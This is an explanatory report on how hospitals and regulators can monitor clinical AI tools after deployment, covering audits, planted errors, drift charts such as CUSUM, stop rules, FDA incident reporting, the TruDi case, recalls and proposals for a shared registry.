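A hospital can best measure a tool by running it silently while clinicians work as usual, before anyone acts on its output. Because the clinicians haven't seen the tool's answers, their diagnoses are a fairer standard for scoring it, and its alerts can't change who gets treated. The hospital can learn how often the tool is right about the hospital's own patients, how many alerts each ward would get, and which is right when the tool and a clinician disagree. The hospital still has to recheck some cases that both labeled normal, since both may have missed the same disease. Silent running can't show how clinicians will respond to the tool's advice.

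The same months can provide a baseline of unaided performance, such as how many fractures the radiologists miss and how long they take. A hospital can't collect this once everyone is using the tool. Without a baseline, a hospital that finds two years later that its radiologists miss 15% of fractures when the software is off won't know whether they have got worse. The Polish colonoscopy researchers could look for a loss of skill only because they had results from before the AI arrived. But patients and staff also change over two years, so the tool isn't necessarily the cause of a difference from the baseline.

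*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic introduces its own radiology software in stages. Staff first check that the right scans reach the software and that it processes them fast enough. Volunteer radiologists then try it in their normal work, and the clinic releases it to everyone else only if this trial suggests it is safe and useful.

### Checking what clinicians accept

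After launch, the hospital needs a log of the advice shown, the action taken, the software version, whether the clinician opened the advice, and her own first answer if she recorded one. Counting how often people use a tool is hard. Cook and colleagues explain that the number of scans processed overstates use, because it's possible that nobody looks at the results, and that the number of results radiologists formally accept or reject understates it, because they can read a result without clicking on anything.

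A log can show that reliance is changing, but not whether the change is good. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a monitoring service with stored chest X-rays at two British NHS trusts. At each trust, four readers each accepted or rejected an AI's findings on 180 X-rays, in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the AI stayed level at one trust. At the other, the researchers' model implies that it rose from about 70% to a little over 80%.

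In their abstract, Luis and colleagues take this rise as a sign of "evolving automation bias". They later concede that the readers may have been learning to trust the AI correctly, since nobody had established which of its findings were right. No single reader's agreement rose enough to cross the alarm limits. Some of the authors work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the monitoring platform.

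A hospital has to recheck a random sample of accepted AI answers to learn whether they were right. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that AI has called normal and cleared without a radiologist. If an audit of 500 accepted answers finds ten errors, the true error rate is probably between 1% and 4%.

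Random audits are much worse at finding rare misses. In the example above, 20 of the 9,500 unflagged scans showed disease, so an audit of 500 of them would find about one. The hospital can find more by adding cases that scored just below the flagging threshold, but it should analyse these separately, because they would make the overall error rate look too high.

The auditor should read each scan without seeing the AI's answer or the first doctor's report, or she may anchor on them and repeat their mistakes. When her reading differs from the report, a third specialist or a follow-up test can settle who was right. Blinding keeps the AI from influencing the reference standard, but it can't reveal a tumour so faint that the software and both doctors missed it. It also takes a lot of a specialist's time, 25 hours for 500 readings at three minutes each.

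Planted errors measure how many of the tool's mistakes reviewers catch. The hospital has to keep them away from care, for example by attaching them to stored scans under invented names. Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50. The estimated catch rate is 60%, and its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.14

or 14 percentage points either way. That is enough to rule out a catch rate of 90%, but not to distinguish 60% from 50%. To estimate the rate to within five points, the hospital would need about 370 planted errors. To detect a fall from 60% to 40% between one year and the next, it would need about 95 each year.

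If fifty planted errors are divided among ten radiologists, each sees only five, so the test can measure the department's performance but can't identify a careless individual. The planted errors must also resemble the tool's real ones, because reviewers will catch more of them if they are too obvious. Reviewers who suspect a test may also look harder than usual, so a hospital would probably do best to tell staff that it plants errors but not when.

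### Drift and control charts

Drift is a change in a system's performance over time caused by changes in patients, practice, data or software. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals should test separately for changes in the data and for loss of performance. Either can happen without the other. A new scanner may alter the images without affecting accuracy, while a new treatment may make a risk score wrong even though patients' recorded data look the same.

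Input checks compare current patients, scanners and image settings with those from when the hospital tested the tool. They are quick because they don't require a diagnosis. At Mayo, software that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept failing, and each failure looked like a separate problem. An annual review traced many of the failures to the large images and thin slices produced by a new type of CT scanner. Without the software's outline, the median turnaround time was 44 minutes instead of 19. Mayo stopped sending scans from the new scanner to the software and began developing a new model.

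An input check can also raise alarms simply because of where its threshold is set. Luis and colleagues used a check that flagged 78 of 898 X-rays, most of which had real problems, such as poor positioning. But the researchers had set the threshold just above the 90th percentile, so the check would have flagged nearly a tenth of the X-rays however good they were.

Checks on results track how often the tool reports each finding. If it reported pneumonia on 8% of X-rays last winter and 14% this winter, either the patients or the software may have changed, and a doctor has to look at the X-rays to find out which. Another approach looks for doubtful answers case by case. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, an AI institute, describes an ensemble of models that estimates the uncertainty of a tool's answer about a possible brain bleed. This could warn a radiologist immediately, unless the models make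 the same mistake as the tool.

A control chart plots a measurement over time, with limits that chance alone would rarely cross. Suppose a hospital audits 100 accepted answers a week and normally finds four errors. The standard deviation of such a count is about two, the square root of four. A common upper limit is three standard deviations above the average, or ten errors in this case. That limit will catch a sudden failure, but a smaller, lasting rise could go unnoticed for months.

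A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects such a rise sooner by adding up the weekly excesses:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is the number of errors in week *t*, and *S* starts at zero. The allowance *k* is roughly halfway between the normal level and the level the hospital wants to detect, and the alarm goes off when *S* exceeds a limit *h*. To detect a doubling from four errors a week to eight, the hospital could set *k* at 6 and *h* at 7. In this invented series, the error rate rises in week 5.

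| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors (*x*) | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| *x* − 6 | −2 | −3 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| *S* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 8 |

No week reaches the ordinary limit of ten, but *S* passes 7 in week 9. A lower *h* would have given an earlier alarm but also more false ones. The alarm shows only that errors have become more common. The software may have changed, the patients may be harder to diagnose, or a stricter auditor may have taken over.

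Luis and colleagues used a version that allows for changes in the mix of patients. It compares each AI result with the probability expected from the patient's age and sex. On a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds, a positive result adds 0.60 to the sum if its expected probability was 10%, but only 0.29 if it was 50%, because a positive result is then less surprising. A negative result subtracts 0.10 if the expected probability of a positive was 10%, and 0.41 if it was 50%.

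Feng and colleagues adapted the method to tools whose alerts change treatment. They follow only untreated patients and compare those with the same predicted risk. If the tool gives a group a 20% risk, about 20% of the untreated patients in that group should have the event, however many others got treatment. This works if doctors choose whom to treat using only the prediction and other recorded facts, or if any bias in their choices stays constant.

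The researchers tried the method on UCSF records with a tool that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart began to climb in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, but didn't cross its limit until late that year. New prescribing practices, a different mix of surgical patients or the infection itself could explain the change. Because the researchers used old records and accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm, the test is better evidence of how the method works than of how quickly a hospital would react.

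A hospital should also break the results down by age, sex, ethnicity, scanner and type of case, because an average can hide a failure in a small group. But an audit of 500 answers would include only about 25 from a minority who make up 5% of patients, and more charts produce more false alarms. If ten independent charts each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40%. Luis and colleagues charted many findings by two AI products and got four alarms. They did not adjust for the number of charts, so some of the alarms were probably due to chance. An alarm for one group is a good reason to audit more of its cases before drawing conclusions.

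### A rule for switching off

Monitoring protects patients only if somebody acts on the results. In a June 2026 commentary for the National Academy of Medicine, Hossein Estiri of Harvard Medical School writes that few institutions can name the performance level at which they would reassess a tool, and he wants them to set stopping criteria before they deploy one. He offers no data on how common such criteria are, but the advice is sensible, because staff who have come to depend on a tool will be reluctant to give it up.

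Stanford Health Care monitors its AI systems using a framework described in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The framework covers whether a system is running properly, how well it performs and what effect it has. The results are meant to help the hospital decide which systems to update, modify or retire.

A simple rule might work like this. If the software attaches results to the wrong patient, anyone on duty can switch it off. If a CUSUM chart crosses its limit, a named doctor has two weeks to audit 200 more cases. If the audit shows that more patients get wrong answers with the software than without it, the hospital switches it off, either for everyone or only for the group of patients with the problem.

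A hospital has to compare care with the tool to care without it, but the baseline from before launch may be out of date. If the doctors have lost skill since then, switching off the tool won't restore the old standard of care, at least not immediately, so the hospital needs to know how well they work without it now.

### Periods without AI

The most direct way to find out whether a tool is causing harm is to turn it off for some shifts or patients and compare the results. Choosing shifts at random makes the comparison fairer than using a fixed schedule, such as the first Monday of each month, because Mondays may be unusual and staff can prepare for them. Randomising patients also helps to evaluate alerts that prevent the events they predict, because some high-risk patients are then treated without the tool's influence. Feng and colleagues mention this option for cases where it is ethical.

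A single hospital has too few missed cancers for periods without AI to reveal a small rise in them, but these periods can reveal changes in more common results. For example, detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22% takes about 810 colonoscopies in each group.

To measure loss of skill, a hospital also needs a record of doctors' performance before AI was introduced. Without one, a wide gap between results with and without AI could mean either that the AI is very good or that the doctors have got worse, a problem the Polish researchers raised.

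The ethics of withholding the tool depend on how good the evidence for it is. If nobody knows whether it helps, a patient treated without it isn't clearly worse off, and a randomised comparison may be the quickest way to find out. Angus and colleagues note that other industries routinely run such comparisons on their business software, while health systems rarely do, possibly because they think people dislike being experimented on. If trials have shown that a tool prevents serious harm, withholding it just to test the staff is much harder to justify.

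A hospital can often avoid the dilemma by having the doctor answer before she sees the AI's advice, because the patient still benefits from that advice. Her first answer may understate her skill, because she knows that help is coming. This method also works poorly for a live procedure such as colonoscopy, which a doctor can't easily repeat. Testing doctors on stored cases or simulators puts no patient at risk, but it is less like real work.

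*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) recommends that health systems require professionals to practise high-impact tasks regularly without AI. A few randomly chosen shifts without AI each year could be enough to measure a department's skill, but probably not to maintain the skills of individual clinicians.

### What hospitals do now

The latest national survey of American hospitals suggests that most check their AI tools in some way. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024. The table shows how many of those hospitals evaluated it.

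| Type of check | At least some models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% |

These figures probably overstate how well hospitals check their models. Hospitals reported on themselves, only about half of those invited responded, and the answers don't show how thorough the checks were. Another 18% didn't know whether anyone had evaluated or monitored their models after launch. The survey covers predictive models but not chatbots or scribes.

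A study in Health Affairs found lower rates, according to Healthcare Dive, with 61% of hospitals that had predictive models testing them for accuracy on their own data and 44% testing them for bias. Chang and colleagues give similar figures, 63% and 44%, for hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models in 2023, so the two reports probably differ mainly in what they count. Both found that hospitals in larger systems were more likely to evaluate their tools. An independent hospital may therefore have to rely on the vendor's claims about how well a tool works.

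Angus and colleagues, however, quote Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, as saying that he doesn't believe any American health system can validate an AI algorithm used in clinical care. He presumably has a higher standard in mind than the hospitals that answered "yes" in the survey. Angus and colleagues also find that most standards for responsible use focus on safety and compliance with procedures rather than whether patients do better. Hospitals can't necessarily rely on vendors to monitor their tools, either. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

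Mayo's programme is a fair example of what good monitoring finds at present. It covers 17 algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Mayo began using the first in 2019 but started monitoring in earnest only in 2024. Weekly counts showed that two algorithms had stopped running. One had stopped receiving scans because technologists had changed the label on that type of scan. A change to the computer systems had cut off the other, which Mayo retired because a similar model was already available. Before the monitoring began, radiologists often had to report missing results themselves.

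These discoveries were worthwhile, but they were all technical faults, and Cook and colleagues don't report how often clinicians accepted a wrong result or whether any patient came to harm. Luis and colleagues lost one trust's records of inputs and AI results before they could analyse them, because the platform kept its raw data for only 30 days. Many missed cancers take far longer than that to appear.

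## Incident reports, regulators and the detection of harm across institutions

A hospital that discovers a serious AI error usually can't tell whether the same software is making the same mistake elsewhere. A national reporting system ought to reveal this. The main one for medical devices in the United States is MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device problems. Most AI errors are probably never reported to it, and the reports it does contain have too little detail to show how dangerous a product is.

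### From the bedside to a national database

Suppose, as an invented example, that hospitals use a program to check chest scans for blood clots in the lungs. It finds nothing on one woman's scan, the radiologist agrees, and the woman goes home and collapses four days later. Her case can drop out at several points before it helps anyone judge the program:

- Nobody notices the error, perhaps because she dies at home and nobody rereads the scan.
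- Nobody blames the software. The radiologist signed the report, so the hospital may record her mistake without asking what the program had shown her.
- Nobody reports it. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain deaths and serious injuries, and manufacturers must also report malfunctions that could cause them. But a program that finds 90% of clots misses one in ten when it is working normally, so it isn't clear that anything malfunctioned.
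- The report doesn't identify the AI. MAUDE sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and the standard codes for device problems put AI in the same category as other software.
- Nobody knows how often hospitals use the program, so the number of reports can't become a rate.

The losses multiply:

useful reports = uses × rate of harmful errors × share noticed × share blamed on the software × share reported × share that identify the AI

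If a million uses lead to 1,000 harmful errors, and the four shares are 40%, 25%, 20% and 50%, the FDA gets ten useful reports. If a newspaper story then doubles the share reported, the FDA gets 20, although patients are no worse off. A rival product with five reports might be twice as safe, or hospitals might use it half as often, or its maker might be worse at reporting.

### What the FDA's reports contain

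Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared to 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products account for 594 of the reports: a machine that identifies microbes in patients' samples and a home blood glucose monitor. (The paper also says that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but in its own table the four most-reported product types make up only 82%.)

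These two products aren't necessarily the most dangerous. Their makers may report more diligently than others, and some of the glucose monitor's reported malfunctions were user errors, such as using expired test strips. A remote heart-rate monitoring system had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

The labels on the reports can also mislead. MAUDE listed two deaths for these devices, both in people who used the glucose monitor, but neither report attributed the death to the monitor. One report labelled "injury" involved a heart scan analysis that wrongly showed no problem. The patient later had serious chest pain and needed an urgent procedure, but the company concluded that a human analyst had made the mistake. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 32% lacked its date, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices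 generally. Without a date, it is hard to tell which version of the software was running.

Some AI failures don't show up in individual cases, so better reporting forms would not solve every problem. If a program gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of a disease and only 30 have it, the program is badly calibrated, but no single case looks like a malfunction. Babic and colleagues add that drift isn't a reportable event. They also describe a hypothetical triage tool so unhelpful that doctors ignore it, a problem nobody would think to report.

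### The TruDi case

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added AI to the system. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News, found that the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before AI was added. Afterwards, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

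According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly after the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong position for instruments inside patients' heads. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two other patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both are suing. One alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology.

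Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the injuries and either TruDi or its AI.

Integra is right about what the reports can prove, but this doesn't show that the AI is safe. Reports rose from about three a year to about 25. An increase in operations could explain this alone only if the number had risen about ninefold, and Reuters gives no figures for operations. Surgeons may also have become more willing to report problems, and the FDA sometimes gets several reports of one incident.

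Even a real rise in errors wouldn't prove that AI caused it. Acclarent says the AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest path between two points. Tracking instruments may be a separate function. Another change to the product, a poorly aligned scan or a surgeon's mistake could also explain an injury. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations that ended in strokes, so the two cases are weaker evidence about the device than two unconnected cases.

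Investigators would need to know how many operations surgeons had performed with each version of the software, and what the screen had shown. If there had been five injuries in 10,000 operations with the old version and 20 in 10,000 with the new one (invented figures), chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. Recordings from the operations might then show whether the AI or the tracking had failed.

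TruDi is one of many AI devices in the database. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices, but only about 115 mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. Many of the others may have nothing to do with AI.

Manufacturers also do much of the investigating themselves. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one. Outsiders can't check whether this conclusion is correct, because the company declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case.

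The FDA may also be less able to investigate than before. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in a key unit left or lost their jobs early in 2025. The government says the agency's standards haven't changed and the agency is still recruiting.

### Recalls and missing clinical evidence

A recall, in which a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a product, is usually better evidence of a fault than an unconfirmed report. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 AI devices. Of these recalls, 109 concerned diagnostic or measurement errors. Nearly all the devices had reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which doesn't require a company to test a new device prospectively on people.

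Of the recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. This is partly because many AI devices are new, and any recall of a device cleared in 2024 would have to be early. But an analysis by Lee and colleagues that allows for this implies that 3.4% of devices had a first recall within a year of clearance, compared with about 1.6% a year over the following two years. Faults therefore do seem to be found early.

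Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective tests, or granting clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data.

A newer study makes the link between recalls and missing clinical evidence look less certain. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices, 43 of which had a recall. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for devices with one. However, it was 12.1% for products that combined software with hardware and 2.1% for standalone software, so hardware could explain part of the gap between devices with and without a study.

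After adjustment for such differences, devices with no clear information about clinical studies had a recall hazard 1.39 times that of devices with a study. The 95% credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52 is compatible with no difference, but Ren and colleagues describe missing information as one of the most significant factors in their model. Requiring better evidence before launch is still sensible, but these results don't show how many recalls it would prevent.

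The same study found problem reports in MAUDE for only 14 of the 43 recalled devices. Adding safety notices from 18 European countries raised the number to 21. The search found nothing in either source for the other 22. It relied on matching names and may have missed some reports, but about half of these recalls seem to have come without any public warning.

Recalls can't reveal most harm from over-reliance either, because a program that performs as its maker promised gives no reason for a recall, even if doctors have stopped checking its answers.

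### The rules on monitoring

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's final guidance on a 2016 law that excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for this exclusion. To qualify, software must also advise a health professional and let her review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them.

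The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support software is more lenient than its predecessor towards software that gives a single recommendation. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such software where only one option is "clinically appropriate", but it doesn't define that term. In an example from Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, software that estimates future heart risk from established clinical data can be exempt, but software that predicts an imminent event is still a device. A sepsis alert would presumably count as a device too.

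The exemption is based on the assumption that a doctor who can review the software's reasoning will do so. There is good reason to doubt this, since many doctors in the experiments on automation bias accepted wrong advice that they were free to check. The reporting duties for devices also don't apply to exempt software, so its maker doesn't have to tell the FDA when a patient comes to harm.

For software that counts as a device, the FDA has shown interest in continuous monitoring but has been slow to require it. Its 2025 draft guidance said manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan", as quoted in *From Bench to Bedside*. In September 2025 the agency asked for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use and to detect changes over time, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025).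 But the FDA's *Request For Public Comment* was for discussion only and proposed no policy change. In January 2026 the agency also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*.

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits many hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, advised hospitals to monitor their AI tools and report safety events confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, so it may have the least effect on hospitals that do little monitoring.

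In the European Union, manufacturers must issue a field safety notice when they act to correct a safety problem. National regulators publish these notices, which Ren and colleagues used as their European source. The EU's AI Act adds monitoring duties for high-risk systems, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. In Great Britain, rules that took effect in June 2025 require manufacturers to monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency.

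A company that sells the same program in several countries has to follow several sets of rules. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of device regulators, describes shared concepts for managing medical AI but states that it doesn't imply any convergence of national rules.

### The reporting gap for chatbots

The American exemption for decision support covers only advice to health professionals, so a chatbot that advises patients can't use it. The separate exemption for patient education may still cover it, as Hiltzik suggests. The FDA has also relaxed its policy on wellness products. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the agency won't focus its oversight on products that measure, for example, blood glucose. Someone might therefore get a reading from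 a wristband and an interpretation from a chatbot without the FDA treating either as a medical device.

Suppose a chatbot tells a man on Friday that his chest pain can wait until Monday, and he has a heart attack on Sunday. The hospital that treats him has no particular reason to ask about the chatbot, which wasn't its product. If the chatbot isn't legally a device, its maker has no duty to file a device report. The maker has the conversation but doesn't know about the heart attack, so neither it nor the hospital has the information needed to connect the two.

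Emergency departments could fill part of this gap by asking patients whether they had consulted a chatbot and what it had advised. Comparing patients who came in late with patients who had the same illness but came in promptly would be more informative than a simple count, which would include people whom a chatbot had rightly sent to hospital. If a chatbot had advised 12% of the late group and 3% of the prompt group to wait (invented figures), that would suggest the advice delayed care, but wouldn't prove it, because people who play down their symptoms may both delay and get more reassuring answers. The study would also miss people who died at home.

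### Licences and staged release

Stronger controls make sense for systems that treat patients without a doctor's approval. In JAMA in May 2026, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed licensing autonomous clinical AI. Wachter and Emanuel publicly disagreed that August about how much doctors will still contribute, so licensing evidently appeals to people with different expectations of AI.

A regulator could grant a medical AI system a licence that is narrower than permission to sell it and that depends on continued results. For example, the regulator could let the system adjust insulin doses but not start treatment, require a report on every 1,000 patients, and suspend the licence if dangerous errors passed a set limit. It would need results much faster than medical boards usually get complaints about doctors, because a faulty update could affect every clinic that uses the system on the same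 day, while a careless doctor harms only her own patients.

Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals is an example of staged release, in which doctors review the AI's decisions before it works more independently. Renewals are a reasonable place to start, because a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. The hard part is noticing changes in the patient, such as pregnancy or failing kidneys.

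If doctors review 300 renewals and find no errors, the dangerous-error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 1,000 dangerous renewals in 100,000. The doctors might also miss what the AI missed if they see only the answers the patient gave it. A staged release therefore needs random checks after the first stage and follow-up through hospital and pharmacy records to see what happened to the patients.

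### What a shared registry would catch

Researchers and policy groups have proposed several ways to pool information about AI failures. Babic and colleagues want manufacturers to report every three months on any significant updates to the training data or changes in the conditions of use. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) would limit extra monitoring to devices whose output is unpredictable and could cause meaningful harm. For these devices, it proposes registries that combine results from many health systems, and periodic retests on existing test data. Ren and colleagues call for a unified surveillance framework, which could link incident reports and safety notices from different countries.

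The timings in the table are rough estimates, because nobody has compared these proposals in practice.

| Proposal | Would catch | How soon | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reports of changes (Babic and colleagues) | Changes that the maker knows about | Within about three months | Changes that nobody has noticed |
| Retests on existing data (Paragon Health Institute) | Updates that make the software worse | At the next retest | Changes in patients or in how doctors use the tool |
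| Pooled results from health systems (Paragon Health Institute) | Small rises in error rates | Months, once the true diagnoses are known | Errors that nobody ever discovers |
| Linked incident reports and notices (Ren and colleagues) | Strange or severe failures | Possibly after a few reports | Ordinary wrong answers |

Pooling results would help most in detecting rare harm. In the earlier breast screening example, one programme needed almost five years of data from each period to detect a rise in missed cancers. Twenty such programmes pooling their data would need about three months from each period, plus the wait for missed cancers to appear.

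The registry would also have to compare hospitals. If the error rate rose from 4% to 8% at one of 20 equally large hospitals, the pooled rate would only reach 4.2%.

A registry should collect the same details as a good hospital log, along with the patient's true diagnosis and the total number of times the AI system was used. Near misses, in which a clinician caught the error in time, are especially useful because they are more common than injuries and can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone.

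Hospitals need to search separately for harm from relying too little on AI. When a doctor dismisses a correct sepsis alert and the patient deteriorates, nobody files a report about the software because it worked. Hospitals could find these cases by checking whether an AI tool had flagged the condition whenever they review a missed diagnosis. Without these cases, a registry would count only the patients whom AI harmed.
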